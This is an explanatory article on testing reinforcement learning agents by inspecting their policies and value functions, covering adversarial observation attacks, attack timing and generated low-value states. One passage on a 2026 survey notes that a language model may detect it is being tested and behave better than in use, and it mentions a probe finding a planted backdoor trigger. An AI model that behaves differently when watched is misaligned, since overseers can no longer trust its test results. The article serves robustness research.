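# Inspecting a reinforcement learning agent's policy and value function to design tests

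## Policies, value functions and what a test looks for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high total reward. Researchers have used it to train agents that play Atari games, chess and Go, and agents that keep simulated robots upright. Most of these agents are neural networks. A trained agent contains a policy, its rule for choosing actions, and often a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. Testing an agent means looking for situations in which it fails, preferably before anyone depends on it. A well-trained agent rarely fails, so a tester who just lets it run may wait a long time to see a failure. Inspecting the policy and value function might shorten the wait if it helps the tester choose which situations to try first.

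### The basic quantities

An agent acts in steps. At each step the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a, gets back a number, the reward r, and the environment moves to a new state. A run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, and most algorithms shrink later rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

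R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The input an agent receives is called an observation, and it is often not the state itself. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the emulator (the program that imitates the games console) kept an internal state, but the agent received only the image on the screen. A tester can falsify an observation without changing the state.

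The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. The other quantities are all defined relative to a policy, here in the form that Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give them:

- V(s) = E[R | s], the value function, is the expected return from state s if the agent goes on acting by its policy.
- Q(s,a) = E[R | s,a], the action value, is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards.
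- A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage, is how much better or worse action a is than what the policy does on average in that state.

In an invented example small enough to work by hand, a robot has to get from a hall to a charging station, either up a ramp or along a ledge. Turning onto either one gives no reward. The ramp always leads to the charger. On the ledge, the robot reaches the charger with probability 0.8 and falls with probability 0.2. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 10, falling gives a reward of -10, and both end the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the trained policy takes the ramp with probability 0.75 and the ledge with probability 0.25.

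The values are easiest to calculate backwards. V(ramp) = 10 and V(ledge) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. Both are one step from the hall, so Q(hall, ramp) = 0.9 × 10 = 9 and Q(hall, ledge) = 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Weighting these Q-values by the policy's action probabilities gives V(hall) = 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5.4 = 8.1.

| State | Action | Q | V | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | turn to the ramp | 9 | 8.1 | +0.9 |
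| Hall | turn to the ledge | 5.4 | 8.1 | −2.7 |
| Ramp | go forward | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ledge | go forward | 6 | 6 | 0 |

All the danger is on the ledge, but the robot has no choice of action there. The choice that matters is in the hall, where the two action values differ by 3.6. This makes the hall a critical state, the literature's term for a state where the agent's own estimates imply that the choice of action matters a lot. A fall is also still avoidable in the hall, meaning another policy could have prevented it.

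V measures reward, so it reflects danger only to the extent that the reward does. If the designer had forgotten the penalty for falling, V(ledge) would be 8 instead of 6, and the robot would fall just as often. Discounting also hides distant danger. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a crash 500 steps ahead enters the value at about 0.7% of its full weight. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, put the effective horizon at around 1/(1 − γ) steps, which here is 100.

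The same paper is the main source for two quantities that one can read as measures of surprise. The temporal-difference error compares the value estimate before a step with what the step brought:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the new state. If the robot steps onto the ledge and then falls, the first step gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 8.1 = −2.7, and the fall gives δ = −10 − 6 = −16. Had it reached the charger, the second number would have been +4. Generalized advantage estimation adds up the errors from a step onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ each time: δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the first error counts, and the estimate for the turn onto the ledge is −2.7. At λ = 1 it is −17.1, which is exactly the return the robot got (−9) minus the return the value function predicted (8.1), in other words the value error with its sign reversed.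 Settings in between trade off two faults. A low λ leans on a value function that may be wrong, and a high λ lets in all the luck of a single episode.

A correct value function can still produce "surprise". The one in the example gives an error of −16 whenever the robot falls, although its errors average out to zero over many crossings of the ledge. It would be worse for a tester if the robot always fell and the value function had learned this, because V(ledge) would then be −10 and the fall would produce no error.

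### Where these quantities sit in real agents

The simplest arrangement has no separate policy. The deep Q-network (DQN) that Mnih and colleagues trained on Atari games in 2013 is a single network that takes in the last four screen images and outputs an estimate of Q for each available action (4 to 18 actions, depending on the game). The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a share of random moves during training that keep it exploring. Training pulls each estimate Q(s,a) towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Because the value estimates determine the agent's moves, an error in them can directly cause a wrong move. During training, every positive reward was replaced by 1 and every negative one by −1, so the estimates are something like a discounted count of scoring events, in which a large reward counts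 the same as a small one.

Actor-critic agents have an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates V. Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained such an agent, called A3C, and A2C is a version that updates synchronously. Their network has a shared body with two outputs, one giving action probabilities and the other a single value. After a stretch of play, the algorithm raises the probability of actions whose estimated advantage was positive and lowers the probability of the rest. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, works on the same principle but removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in one update. In the best setting they tested, the incentive disappears beyond a 20% change. In their robot-control experiments, the policy and the value function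 shared no parameters. When the body is shared, a feature found on the way to the value output may also feed the policy. When the networks are separate, the critic can represent a hazard that the actor does not, or the other way round.

The critic helps train the actor but plays no part in choosing actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says the critic reduces variance and speeds up learning. *Pre-training Neural Networks with Human Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) similarly describes the actor as taking the actions and the critic as supplying a baseline for judging them. An operator can remove the critic after training without changing the agent's behaviour, and some language-model agents never had one. A low value estimate from a critic is therefore a prediction about the actor that does not affect which action the actor takes.

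AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, shogi and Go, uses a network with two outputs, (p, v) = f(s), described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The output p gives a probability for every move, and v is the expected result, between −1 (loss) and +1 (win). *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) calls them the policy head and value head, which are now the usual names. Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which simulates continuations and favours moves that have a high probability from the policy head, lead to positions with a high average value, and have few visits so far. The program then chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one. Training brings the value head's output closer to the actual results of games and the policy head's output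 closer to the search's choices.

Here the value estimate does affect play, and a bad estimate for a position several moves ahead can change the move the agent makes. The search was also selective. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional chess engine the agent beat, so the agent's play depended heavily on the network's outputs. An agent of this kind has in effect two policies, the raw policy head and the policy head combined with search, and they may fail in different positions.

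Ordinary actor-critic agents pose a milder version of the same problem, because they can either sample an action from the policy's probabilities or always take the most likely one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that always taking the most likely action roughly halved their simulated driver's failure probability. The robot in the hall would stop falling, since it would always take the ramp. A test therefore has to run the agent with the same way of choosing actions that it will have in use.

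### Failures, and three ways of provoking them

A failure is an outcome that the tester has defined in advance as unacceptable. Uesato and colleagues counted a failure when the driving agent hit a wall, or when the head of a simulated humanoid whose task was to stand was below a fixed height. Recording only whether each episode contains a failure is cruder than scoring it, but it prevents a good average from hiding a rare disaster.

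The most direct test starts the agent in the conditions it would normally meet. In the driving case a condition was the shape of the track, drawn from a fixed distribution, and for the humanoid it was a starting pose. The experimenters took the poses from recordings of another trained agent and discarded every recording that ended in a fall, to make sure that the task was feasible from each pose. Without such a precaution, a tester can end up with starts from which no agent could succeed, and failures there reveal little about the agent being tested. Chance also affects what happens after the start, so each starting condition has its own failure probability. Averaging these probabilities over the natural distribution gives the overall failure rate p. For the robot in the hall, p is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, or an average of one fall in twenty episodes.

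Another kind of test alters what the agent observes. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes this as replacing an observation x with a nearby x′, usually within a distance ε of x, while the true state stays the same. The alteration can do harm only by changing the agent's decision at that step. Suppose a tester edits the robot's camera image until the policy picks the ledge every time. The robot now falls in one episode out of five, although the ledge is no more dangerous than before.

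The tester can also leave the observations alone and put an opponent into the environment. The usual way is to train a second agent, an adversarial policy, whose reward is the first one's failure. Perhaps it learns to park across the ramp. Everything on the first robot's camera is then true, the ledge is the only way left, and the falls again go up to one in five. (Schott and colleagues class interference of this sort as altered dynamics, and their "adversarial policy" covers any trained attacker, including one that tampers with observations. Here the term means only an agent that acts in the same environment.)

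These tests are different because an agent can pass one and fail another. If the robot is taught always to take the ramp, the natural falls disappear, but the parked rival still defeats it. If it is given a camera that nobody can tamper with, the edited images stop working, but the natural failure rate stays at one in twenty. A natural test can measure how often the agent will fail in use. A failure under edited images or against an opponent shows that a weakness exists and how someone might exploit it, but not how often the agent will fail. How much the weakness matters depends on how plausible the interference is. The interference also has to be limited, because, as Schott and colleagues note, a policy trained to withstand every possible alteration would end up choosing its actions uniformly at random. For this sort of reason, Uesato and colleagues looked only for natural failures and restricted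 their search to inputs from the distribution on which the agent had trained.

### Why random testing is slow

Suppose that each episode fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n episodes in a row all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to come down to 0.05, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For the robot, with p = 0.05, the rule gives 60 episodes and the exact answer is 59. For an agent that fails once in 10,000 episodes it gives 30,000. The same limit appears in an appendix of Uesato and colleagues, where the chance of missing every failure in c/p episodes tends to e⁻ᶜ. (They add that 2/p episodes leave a better than even chance of seeing nothing, which must be a slip, since e⁻² is about 14%.)

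By the same rule, after n episodes without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car maker for whom a single accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show with 95% confidence that the car is worth putting on the road, the company would have to drive some 300 million miles without an accident. Simulated agents pose the same problem. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so exposing a failure required more episodes than training did.

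Those 3/p runs are only enough to find one failure. Estimating the failure rate takes more, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of failures seen, and an estimate good to within about 10% requires around a hundred failures. Finding a different kind of failure may also take more runs if it is rarer than the first. Anything that can rank starting situations by how likely the agent is to fail in them, even roughly, would therefore save a tester a lot of running time.

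### What the tester can get at

How much of the policy and value function a tester can inspect depends on their access. With white-box access, the tester can read the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). The tester can also compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input would most change the output. With grey-box access, the tester can feed in any input and read the outputs, such as the action probabilities or the value estimate, but cannot see the computation in between. With black-box access, the tester can only watch the agent behave.

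Authors draw these boundaries differently. Schott and colleagues use two levels, and much of what they call black-box is grey-box by this division, since the attacker may query the network without limit. They report a large difference in the computation needed to alter observations. The simplest gradient attack needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while methods that rely on queries alone typically need hundreds or thousands of queries for each altered observation. A similar ratio may or may not hold for finding natural failures.

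Access to the environment is separate from access to the agent. Uesato and colleagues assume a tester who can choose the starting condition but can't control the chance events that follow, and who needs nothing from inside the network at test time. Such a tester could estimate V by starting the agent many times from the same state and averaging the returns, because V as defined above depends only on the policy and the environment. This would give the true value, within sampling error, but would take many episodes for every state. The critic estimates V with a single query, but its estimate includes any errors it has learned, and it is available only if the people who released the agent also released the critic.

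## Three views on whether looking inside an agent helps to find its failures

Researchers disagree about how many test episodes a look inside the agent can save. On what could be called the inspection view, testers should use the agent's internals to choose their tests. On the search view, a strong search finds the failures without anyone having to understand the agent first. On the intervention view, inspection produces hypotheses that have no value until somebody tests them by changing the game state, the activations or the weights and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Some of the papers below support more than one of these views.

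### The inspection view: internals should aim the test

*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) starts from an analogy between attacking reinforcement learning agents and attacking image classifiers. Attacks on classifiers that use gradients need fewer queries than a blind search through possible changes to the image, and they usually work better. The standard way of training an adversarial policy resembles the blind search, because the adversary treats its target as part of the environment and learns about it only by playing against it. Gradients cannot flow from the reward back through the environment to the actions, so the gradient method can't be applied directly. But the adversary can still receive the numbers that the target's network computes while they play.

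Put as an argument, the view has these premises:

1. An agent's network computes things that an observer would otherwise have to infer from many episodes, such as what the agent is about to do and how good its prospects are.
2. Some of these quantities are related to where the agent is weak.
3. The developer can read them cheaply, and an attacker usually cannot read them at all.

If all of this is true, a developer who tests an agent only from the outside gives up an advantage over the people who will later try to break it. Casper and colleagues extend the point to outside auditors, who may need to do more than query a system through its public interface.

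They support the second premise by explaining what each piece of information is good for. The target's action probabilities give the adversary a glimpse of the next move. The activations show how the target represents the situation. The value estimate helps because the adversary has to learn a value function of its own, and in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss,

V_adversary(s) ≈ −V_target(s)

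so the target's critic supplies most of the answer with the sign reversed. The relation is looser than it looks, though. The critic learned its estimates against the opponents it met in training, and if a new adversary has found a real weakness, those estimates will be too optimistic.

Nothing so far requires a person to understand the agent's internals. The adversary receives the activations as a row of numbers and learns to use them by trial and error. In a more demanding version of this view, a person reads the internals and chooses the tests. In the robot example, the tester would see that V is 6 on the ledge and 10 on the ramp, and would start some episodes on the ledge. The robot falls from there one time in five instead of one in twenty, so a 95% chance of seeing a fall takes 14 episodes instead of 59. This works only because the critic's value estimates already reflect the danger.

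### The search view: a strong search needs no understanding

The search view starts from the fact that a failure is an event in the environment. If a car hits the wall, it has failed, regardless of why the tester chose that track. Poor guidance about where to look for failures wastes episodes and may miss some failures, but it can't produce a false one. An explanation of the agent's inner workings, by contrast, can be wrong and still look convincing.

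The next premise is that outcomes alone can guide a search for failures. In 2019, Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies this way, with only black-box access to a fixed target. In much ordinary software testing, the tester likewise generates inputs, watches for crashes, and reads the code after finding a crash to explain. Testing an agent this way also saves the tester from having to explain parts of it that never cause failures.

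The search works poorly when the agent almost never fails, because nearly all the outcomes are passes and provide nothing to guide the search. Uesato and colleagues address this with a failure predictor, a function f(x) that estimates the probability of failure from starting condition x. With a perfect predictor, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the condition where f is highest. To get enough failures to train a predictor, they use earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often because it was still learning.

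Their reasoning is easiest to follow in a simplified case where the probability splits into two factors:

f(x,θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

Here g(x) is how hard the situation is, and h(θ) is how prone version θ of the agent is to failure. Suppose the finished agent fails once in 10,000 episodes and an early version fails once in 100. Because the early version fails a hundred times as often, g can be learned from it in a hundredth of the episodes. The predictor may get h badly wrong for the finished agent, but this doesn't affect the search, because h multiplies g by the same amount in every situation and so doesn't change how the situations rank.

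Real agents don't split so neatly. The method requires early versions of the agent to fail in ways related to the final version's failures, and Uesato and colleagues say it is insufficient otherwise. The tester never has to look inside the network but does need a record of training, which is also a kind of privileged access that an outside auditor may not have.

### The intervention view: an inspection yields hypotheses

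Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, discuss saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of the screen affects the network's output. Their argument also applies to other kinds of inspection. The explanation of a map comes from the person viewing it, who looks at the bright patches, watches the agent play, and supplies concepts such as "enemy" or "aiming" from their own understanding of the game. The agent may divide up the screen quite differently. Several explanations will usually fit the same map, so the fit is weak evidence for any one of them. A tester can distinguish between them by making a change to the game for which they predict different results.

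Some explanations predict nothing definite. One published claim held that an Atari agent had noticed a diver on the screen, misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it, and it is hard to think of an observation that would refute the "misunderstood". Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for three. They propose a fixed form for such claims:

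{concepts} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

Their main example comes from Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A tunnel through the bricks lets the ball reach the top layers. The bricks are salient, and the popular explanation is that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to send the ball there. An experimenter can test this by shifting the tunnel sideways. If the explanation is right, the saliency should move with the tunnel, but it did not reliably do so. The experimenter should make the change in the game's state and let the game redraw the screen, because blurring or masking pixels can produce images that the game would never show, and the network's output on those may mean little. Some hypotheses can be rejected without an experiment if ordinary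 recordings show that the two things supposed to be linked don't vary together.

Someone who holds this view can accept either of the others, because it concerns what justifies a conclusion, not where to look first. It requires testers to do more than inspect the agent. They may choose starting states by their value estimates, as long as they then run the agent from those states. They may also collect failures by blind search, inspect the network for a cause, and then change the suspected cause to see whether the failures stop.

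Whether a tester needs to intervene depends on the claim. A tester can check a correlation, such as "the agent fails more often from states with a low value estimate", by running the agent from low-value states and from randomly chosen ones. Checking a causal claim, such as "the agent falls because it does not register the ledge", requires moving the ledge or changing its appearance. Correlations are enough for a tester who only wants a list of failures. Interventions matter more to whoever has to repair the agent, because a wrong account of the cause will lead to the wrong repair.

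### Where the views part

The three views disagree mainly on five points, and experiments can provide evidence on each. The predictions in the table follow from the arguments above, but a supporter of one view need not accept every prediction in its column.

| Disputed point | Inspection view | Search view | Intervention view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do value estimates register failures? | Yes. Low or falling estimates and large value errors point to states where the agent fails. | Not the rare ones. A predictor trained on failures ranks states better. | Perhaps. The states picked out must beat randomly chosen ones when the agent runs. |
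| Do saliency and features show what drives behaviour? | Often enough to suggest good tests. | It makes no difference to finding failures, though it may help to explain them. | Not by themselves. Many readings will fail when the game state changes. |
| Do decodable concepts predict errors? | Yes. Where the agent's activations misrepresent something it needs, it will go wrong. | They add little to a good record of behaviour. | They may, but decoding a concept does not show that the agent uses it. |
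| Does internal access save cost? | Yes. The same search needs fewer episodes. | Little, once the tester counts the work of getting and using the access. | No fixed prediction. Only a comparison at equal budgets can tell. |
| Do the answers hold for language-model agents? | Yes, and internals matter more if a model behaves differently under test. | Search carries over, while inspection gets harder as models grow. | Each result needs a fresh test on the new kind of agent. |

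Whether value estimates help is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Uesato and colleagues note that their failure predictor is itself the undiscounted value function of an adversary who earns 1 for each failure. If an agent's only reward were −1 for a failure, also without discounting, its true value function would be V(x) = −f(x), and its critic would be a failure predictor. Other rewards, discounting and learning errors make the critic differ from a failure predictor. The humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes trained for 300,000. At its final failure rate, it would fall fewer than three times in that many episodes, which gives a critic very little to learn from. However, a critic learns from every reward. If the reward drops when the humanoid totters, the value estimate might indicate a risk of a kind of fall that never occurred in training.

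The two sides don't always count the same resources. Uesato and colleagues assume that running the agent, or paying people to supervise it, costs far more than evaluating a network, so they mainly count episodes. Casper and colleagues count the timesteps an adversary needs in training. Neither measure includes the hours a person spends interpreting the agent's internals. Those hours could quickly be justified for a physical car, where every mile is expensive, but might never be for an Atari game that runs thousands of times faster than a person can read a saliency map.

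### The argument in 2026

The broadest recent assessment is a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They examine whether mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, makes AI systems safer. They conclude that the link between understanding and safety is an assumption that remains "largely untested". Their evidence comes mostly from transformers, the type of network behind current language models, so it applies directly to the last row of the table but only by analogy to game-playing agents, many of which use other designs.

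On saliency and probes, the survey's position is close to the intervention view. Barez and colleagues recommend saliency methods for triage, debugging and a first audit, but consider them insufficient for establishing how the network computes its output. They recommend probes, small models that read a chosen concept from the activations, for producing hypotheses and for early detection, but advise against using them to judge a model's safety. In one case they describe, a probe accurately identified the inputs that triggered a language model's deliberately planted bad behaviour, without anyone having to show that the model used the signal the probe was reading. An inspection can therefore help a tester choose tests even if it doesn't explain the agent's behaviour.

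The survey's criticism of behavioural testing supports the inspection view most. Two models can give the same outputs on a test set even though one relies on a shortcut that fails in new conditions. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. This is a more serious problem for the search view than anything in the robot example, because a search guided by outcomes cannot use failures that don't occur during testing. The search view also gets some support. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for reading internals gave no clear gain to automated agents that audit language models. They treat testing from outside and analysis from inside as complementary. Unlike the inspection view, they suggest starting with behavioural tests, which take fewer resources, and using the results to decide which behaviours to analyse internally.

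The survey is less clear on whether an inspection can show that a failure is absent. Barez and colleagues list this among the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most needed, since behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present. But they also warn against concluding that a model has no mechanism for deception because nobody found one, and give the hypothetical example of an analysis that covers only 30% of the model's computations. An inspection that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret at present. Random testing has an advantage here, because a run of passes puts an upper limit on the failure rate, provided that the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests and meets the same range of situations.

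## Can an agent's value estimates point to its failures?

Value estimates are the easiest part of an agent to read, and a tester can use them to rank thousands of states without running an episode. Researchers have used value estimates, and the closely related gap between an agent's best and worst actions, to choose when to disturb an agent and to create situations where its value estimate is low. It is harder to establish whether an undisturbed agent fails in those states.

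### Choosing the moment by the action gap

An attack that alters every image an agent receives wastes most of its effort, as Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away, but loses the point if the ball is about to arrive. Ideally an attacker would pick the few steps that reduce the return most. But an episode of L steps offers 2ᴸ ways to choose them, and each alteration changes what the agent sees afterwards. Lin and colleagues therefore used a rule of thumb, which is to attack only when the agent strongly prefers one action to another. For an actor-critic agent, they measure the preference as

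c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s)

or the probability of the most likely action minus that of the least likely. The attacker strikes whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β. For a DQN agent, they first convert the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(a) = e^(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ e^(Q(s,b)/T)

The sum runs over all actions b, and the temperature T controls how sharply differences in Q turn into differences in probability. They set T to 1. With invented Q-values for two Pong states, the calculation gives:

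| State | Q(up) | Q(stay) | Q(down) | Probabilities | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far away | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.340, 0.333, 0.327 | 0.01 |
| Ball about to arrive | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.00 | 0.69, 0.21, 0.10 | 0.59 |

With β = 0.3, the attacker does nothing while the ball is far away. When the ball is about to arrive, the attacker alters the image so that the agent moves down, its least preferred action.

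Errors that shift all the Q-values in a state by the same amount do not affect c, but the scale of the rewards does. If every reward in the game were 100 times as large, c in the first state would rise from 0.01 to 0.85, so a threshold that works in one game may be useless in another. The two formulas can also disagree about the same agent. For the robot in the hall, the action probabilities give c = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, while the Q-values of 9 and 5.4 give c = 0.95. On the ledge, where the robot falls, c is 0, so an attacker or tester who looks for large values of c may stop some time before the danger.

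Lin and colleagues tested the attack on A3C and DQN agents in five Atari games. In each game, they tried a range of thresholds to find the lowest attack rate that reduced the agent's reward as much as attacking at every step. On average, this rate was 25% of the steps. They did not compare it with attacking a random 25% of the steps, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in attacks came from using the agent's preferences.

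Kos and Song (2017) make a fairer comparison in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*. They altered the images of an A3C agent playing Pong only when its critic's estimate for the unaltered image was above 1.4. They chose high values to disrupt the agent when it was about to score. This did much more damage than altering every tenth image regardless of the value, with a similar number of alterations per episode (about 120 versus about 125). The value estimate therefore helped in choosing which images to alter, though the evidence is from one game and one algorithm.

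Both experiments find moments when a forced error would do a lot of damage, but an agent may play well at those moments if nobody interferes. To find natural failures, a tester needs to know where the agent chooses badly by itself, and a large action gap doesn't show that the agent ranks its actions incorrectly.

### Attackers that learn or plan the timing

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, let an attacker learn when to strike. Their game was CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 for every step, up to 500. At each step the attacker could do nothing, or pay 1 to make the agent take the action with the lowest Q-value. At the end it received the points that the agent had failed to earn. The trained attackers needed on average about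 seven interventions against a DQN agent, eight against PPO and nine against A2C, and took away around 490 of the 500 points each time. (The PPO and A2C critics estimate only V. Behzadan and Hsu obtained action values by looking one step ahead, Q(s,a) = r + γV(s′), which a tester with a simulator can do for any critic.)

Most of the interventions came in the first steps of the episode. Behzadan and Hsu take this to contradict an assumption they attribute to Lin and colleagues, that attacks work best near the end. Lin and colleagues actually propose attacking at critical moments, whenever these occur, although in their Pong example the critical moment is shortly before the agent would lose the point.

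Still, the result shows a weakness in using the agent's own value estimates to time attacks. The agent loses 490 points if it drops the pole at step 10, but only 100 if it drops it at step 400. It observes the position and speed of the cart and pole but not the step number, so identical observations get the same value estimate at both steps. The attacker could learn from the final score that earlier failures lose more points.

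The action gap also considers only the current step, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) object in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and it doesn't apply to agents with continuous actions, such as a steering angle. Their attacker uses a learned model of the environment to predict where the agent will be a few steps later if nobody interferes. It also predicts where the agent would end up after every short sequence of forced actions, and attacks if one of them changes the predicted outcome enough. In TORCS, a driving simulator, they measured the change by the car's distance from the centre of the road. The attack needed one step in TORCS and two in Pong and Breakout.

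Sun and colleagues contrast this with the 25% that Lin and colleagues needed. The comparison is loose, because Lin and colleagues' average comes from five games that include neither TORCS nor Breakout. But it suggests that predicting consequences can be a better way to find decisive moments than using the agent's preferences. However, somebody has to write a measure of damage for each task. Sun and colleagues also tried using the reward as the measure, but their reward predictions became inaccurate further ahead. Their second attacker didn't need such a measure. It used the agent's reward to learn when to attack, and needed fewer than five steps in four simulated robot tasks. StateMask, a later method, also learns from final rewards which steps matter.

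### Creating states with a low value

A tester who ranks recorded states by value can find only situations that have already occurred. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, create new ones. They use a generator, a network that learns to produce plausible game screens, and search its images for ones that give the agent's output a desired property. They restricted the search to these images because starting from a random image and adjusting its pixels had produced images that looked nothing like the game.

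They first record 10,000 frames while the agent plays, with a random action 10% of the time. The generator is a kind of variational autoencoder. One half, the encoder, compresses a frame into a code in a 100-dimensional space, called the latent space, and the other half, the decoder, rebuilds the frame from the code. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

- The reconstruction loss penalises differences between the original frame and the rebuilt one. A ball a few pixels wide makes almost no difference to an ordinary loss of this kind, so they give more weight to pixels that strongly affect the agent's policy.
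- The agent loss penalises differences between the agent's outputs, such as its Q-values, on the original and rebuilt frames. It discourages frames that look right to a person but would make the agent act differently.
- The regularising loss keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from this distribution usually decodes into a plausible frame.

To test the generator, agents played from rebuilt frames. The Pong agent scored 14 on average from real frames and −8 from frames rebuilt by an ordinary autoencoder. Weighting the pixels raised the score to 4, and the full method restored it to 14. In Q*bert, the agent scored only 31 with the full method, compared with 64 from real frames. The generator's frames for that game evidently lacked something the agent needed, so the agent's reactions to them are less informative.

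The search starts from a random point in latent space. The decoder turns the point into a frame, the agent evaluates the frame, and gradients through both networks indicate how to move the point. This requires white-box access. A penalty keeps the point from straying far from the normal distribution. Rupprecht and colleagues define several objectives for the search:

- To find states in which the agent favours a particular action, such as braking, the search raises the value of that action.
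- To find states that look bad whatever the agent does, it lowers the highest Q-value.
- To find states that look good whatever the agent does, it raises the lowest Q-value.
- To find critical states, it increases the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values.

The signs in their formulas do not all fit a search by minimisation, but their text makes clear what each objective is for. Instead of the plain maximum they use a smooth version,

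Σ qᵢe^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ)

which is an average of the Q-values q₁, q₂, … that gives most of the weight to the largest. The number β here controls how sharply it does so, and has nothing to do with the attack threshold.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. For each action, Rupprecht and colleagues searched for states in which the agent gave that action a high value. Many of the frames they found showed a nearly empty oxygen meter, whatever the action. Moving up is the only sensible action in such a state, so the agent apparently had not learned to surface when it was short of air. They then ran the agent several times, and it mostly died from suffocation rather than collision. The flaw was real, but a tester who had started by watching several episodes would have seen how the agent died without spending four hours training a generator.

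Their driving experiment is more interesting because ordinary runs would probably not have exposed the failure. They trained an A2C agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe, then generated states that the agent gave a low value. The 16 frames they published contain other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none shows the car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent had not learned how serious it was to hit a pedestrian, so they moved it to an environment where people crossed while looking at their phones. They report that it ran people over there, but not how often.

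Rupprecht and colleagues found this failure because they knew what a driver should fear and noticed that it was missing from the frames the low-value search produced. Their explanation may be wrong. The generator had learned from frames in which people rarely, if ever, stepped out in front of the car, so perhaps it could not draw such a scene. They report that 73% of the created frames differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels, which shows that the generator could produce new frames but not that it could produce this kind. The collisions confirm the failure under either explanation. To find out which is right, a tester could put a pedestrian in front of the car in the simulator and read the value estimate.

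### When a low value reveals a failure

Finding a failure by searching for low values depends on the critic's estimate being right in the state where the policy fails.

| | Value estimate right | Value estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy sound** | The value is high and the agent does well. There is nothing to find. | The value is too low. The tester runs the agent and finds no failure. |
| **Policy failing** | The value is low and the agent does badly. A search for low values finds the failure. | The value is too high. The failure appears only after a run, as a large value error. |

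If Rupprecht and colleagues are right about their driving agent, its value estimate was too high when it failed. The Go program KataGo also had too high an estimate in positions that it misjudged as won. Such failures may well be common, because the actor and critic learn from the same episodes. If a hazard never came up in training, the policy has not learned to avoid it, and the critic has not learned to lower its value estimate when the hazard is present.

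To measure value error, a tester has to run the agent, often many times. Suppose the robot's critic still estimates the ledge's value at 6, but the ledge has crumbled and the robot now always falls. The first run gives a value error of 16, which could be bad luck. Three falls in a row would happen only once in 125 attempts if the critic's estimate were correct. A smaller error takes many more runs to detect. If the probability of falling has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the ledge's true value is 4. Each run returns either 10 or −10, so it takes about 80 runs from the ledge to reduce the standard error of the average return to 1, half the size of the critic's error.

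Value error is therefore not much help in choosing where to start, but it can help a tester sort through episodes after running them. Researchers studying an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun used it to filter episodes for surprises. An episode can also go much worse than the critic predicted without ending in failure, and such episodes could guide a search when there are hardly any failures to learn from.

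### Hopeless states and avoidable failures

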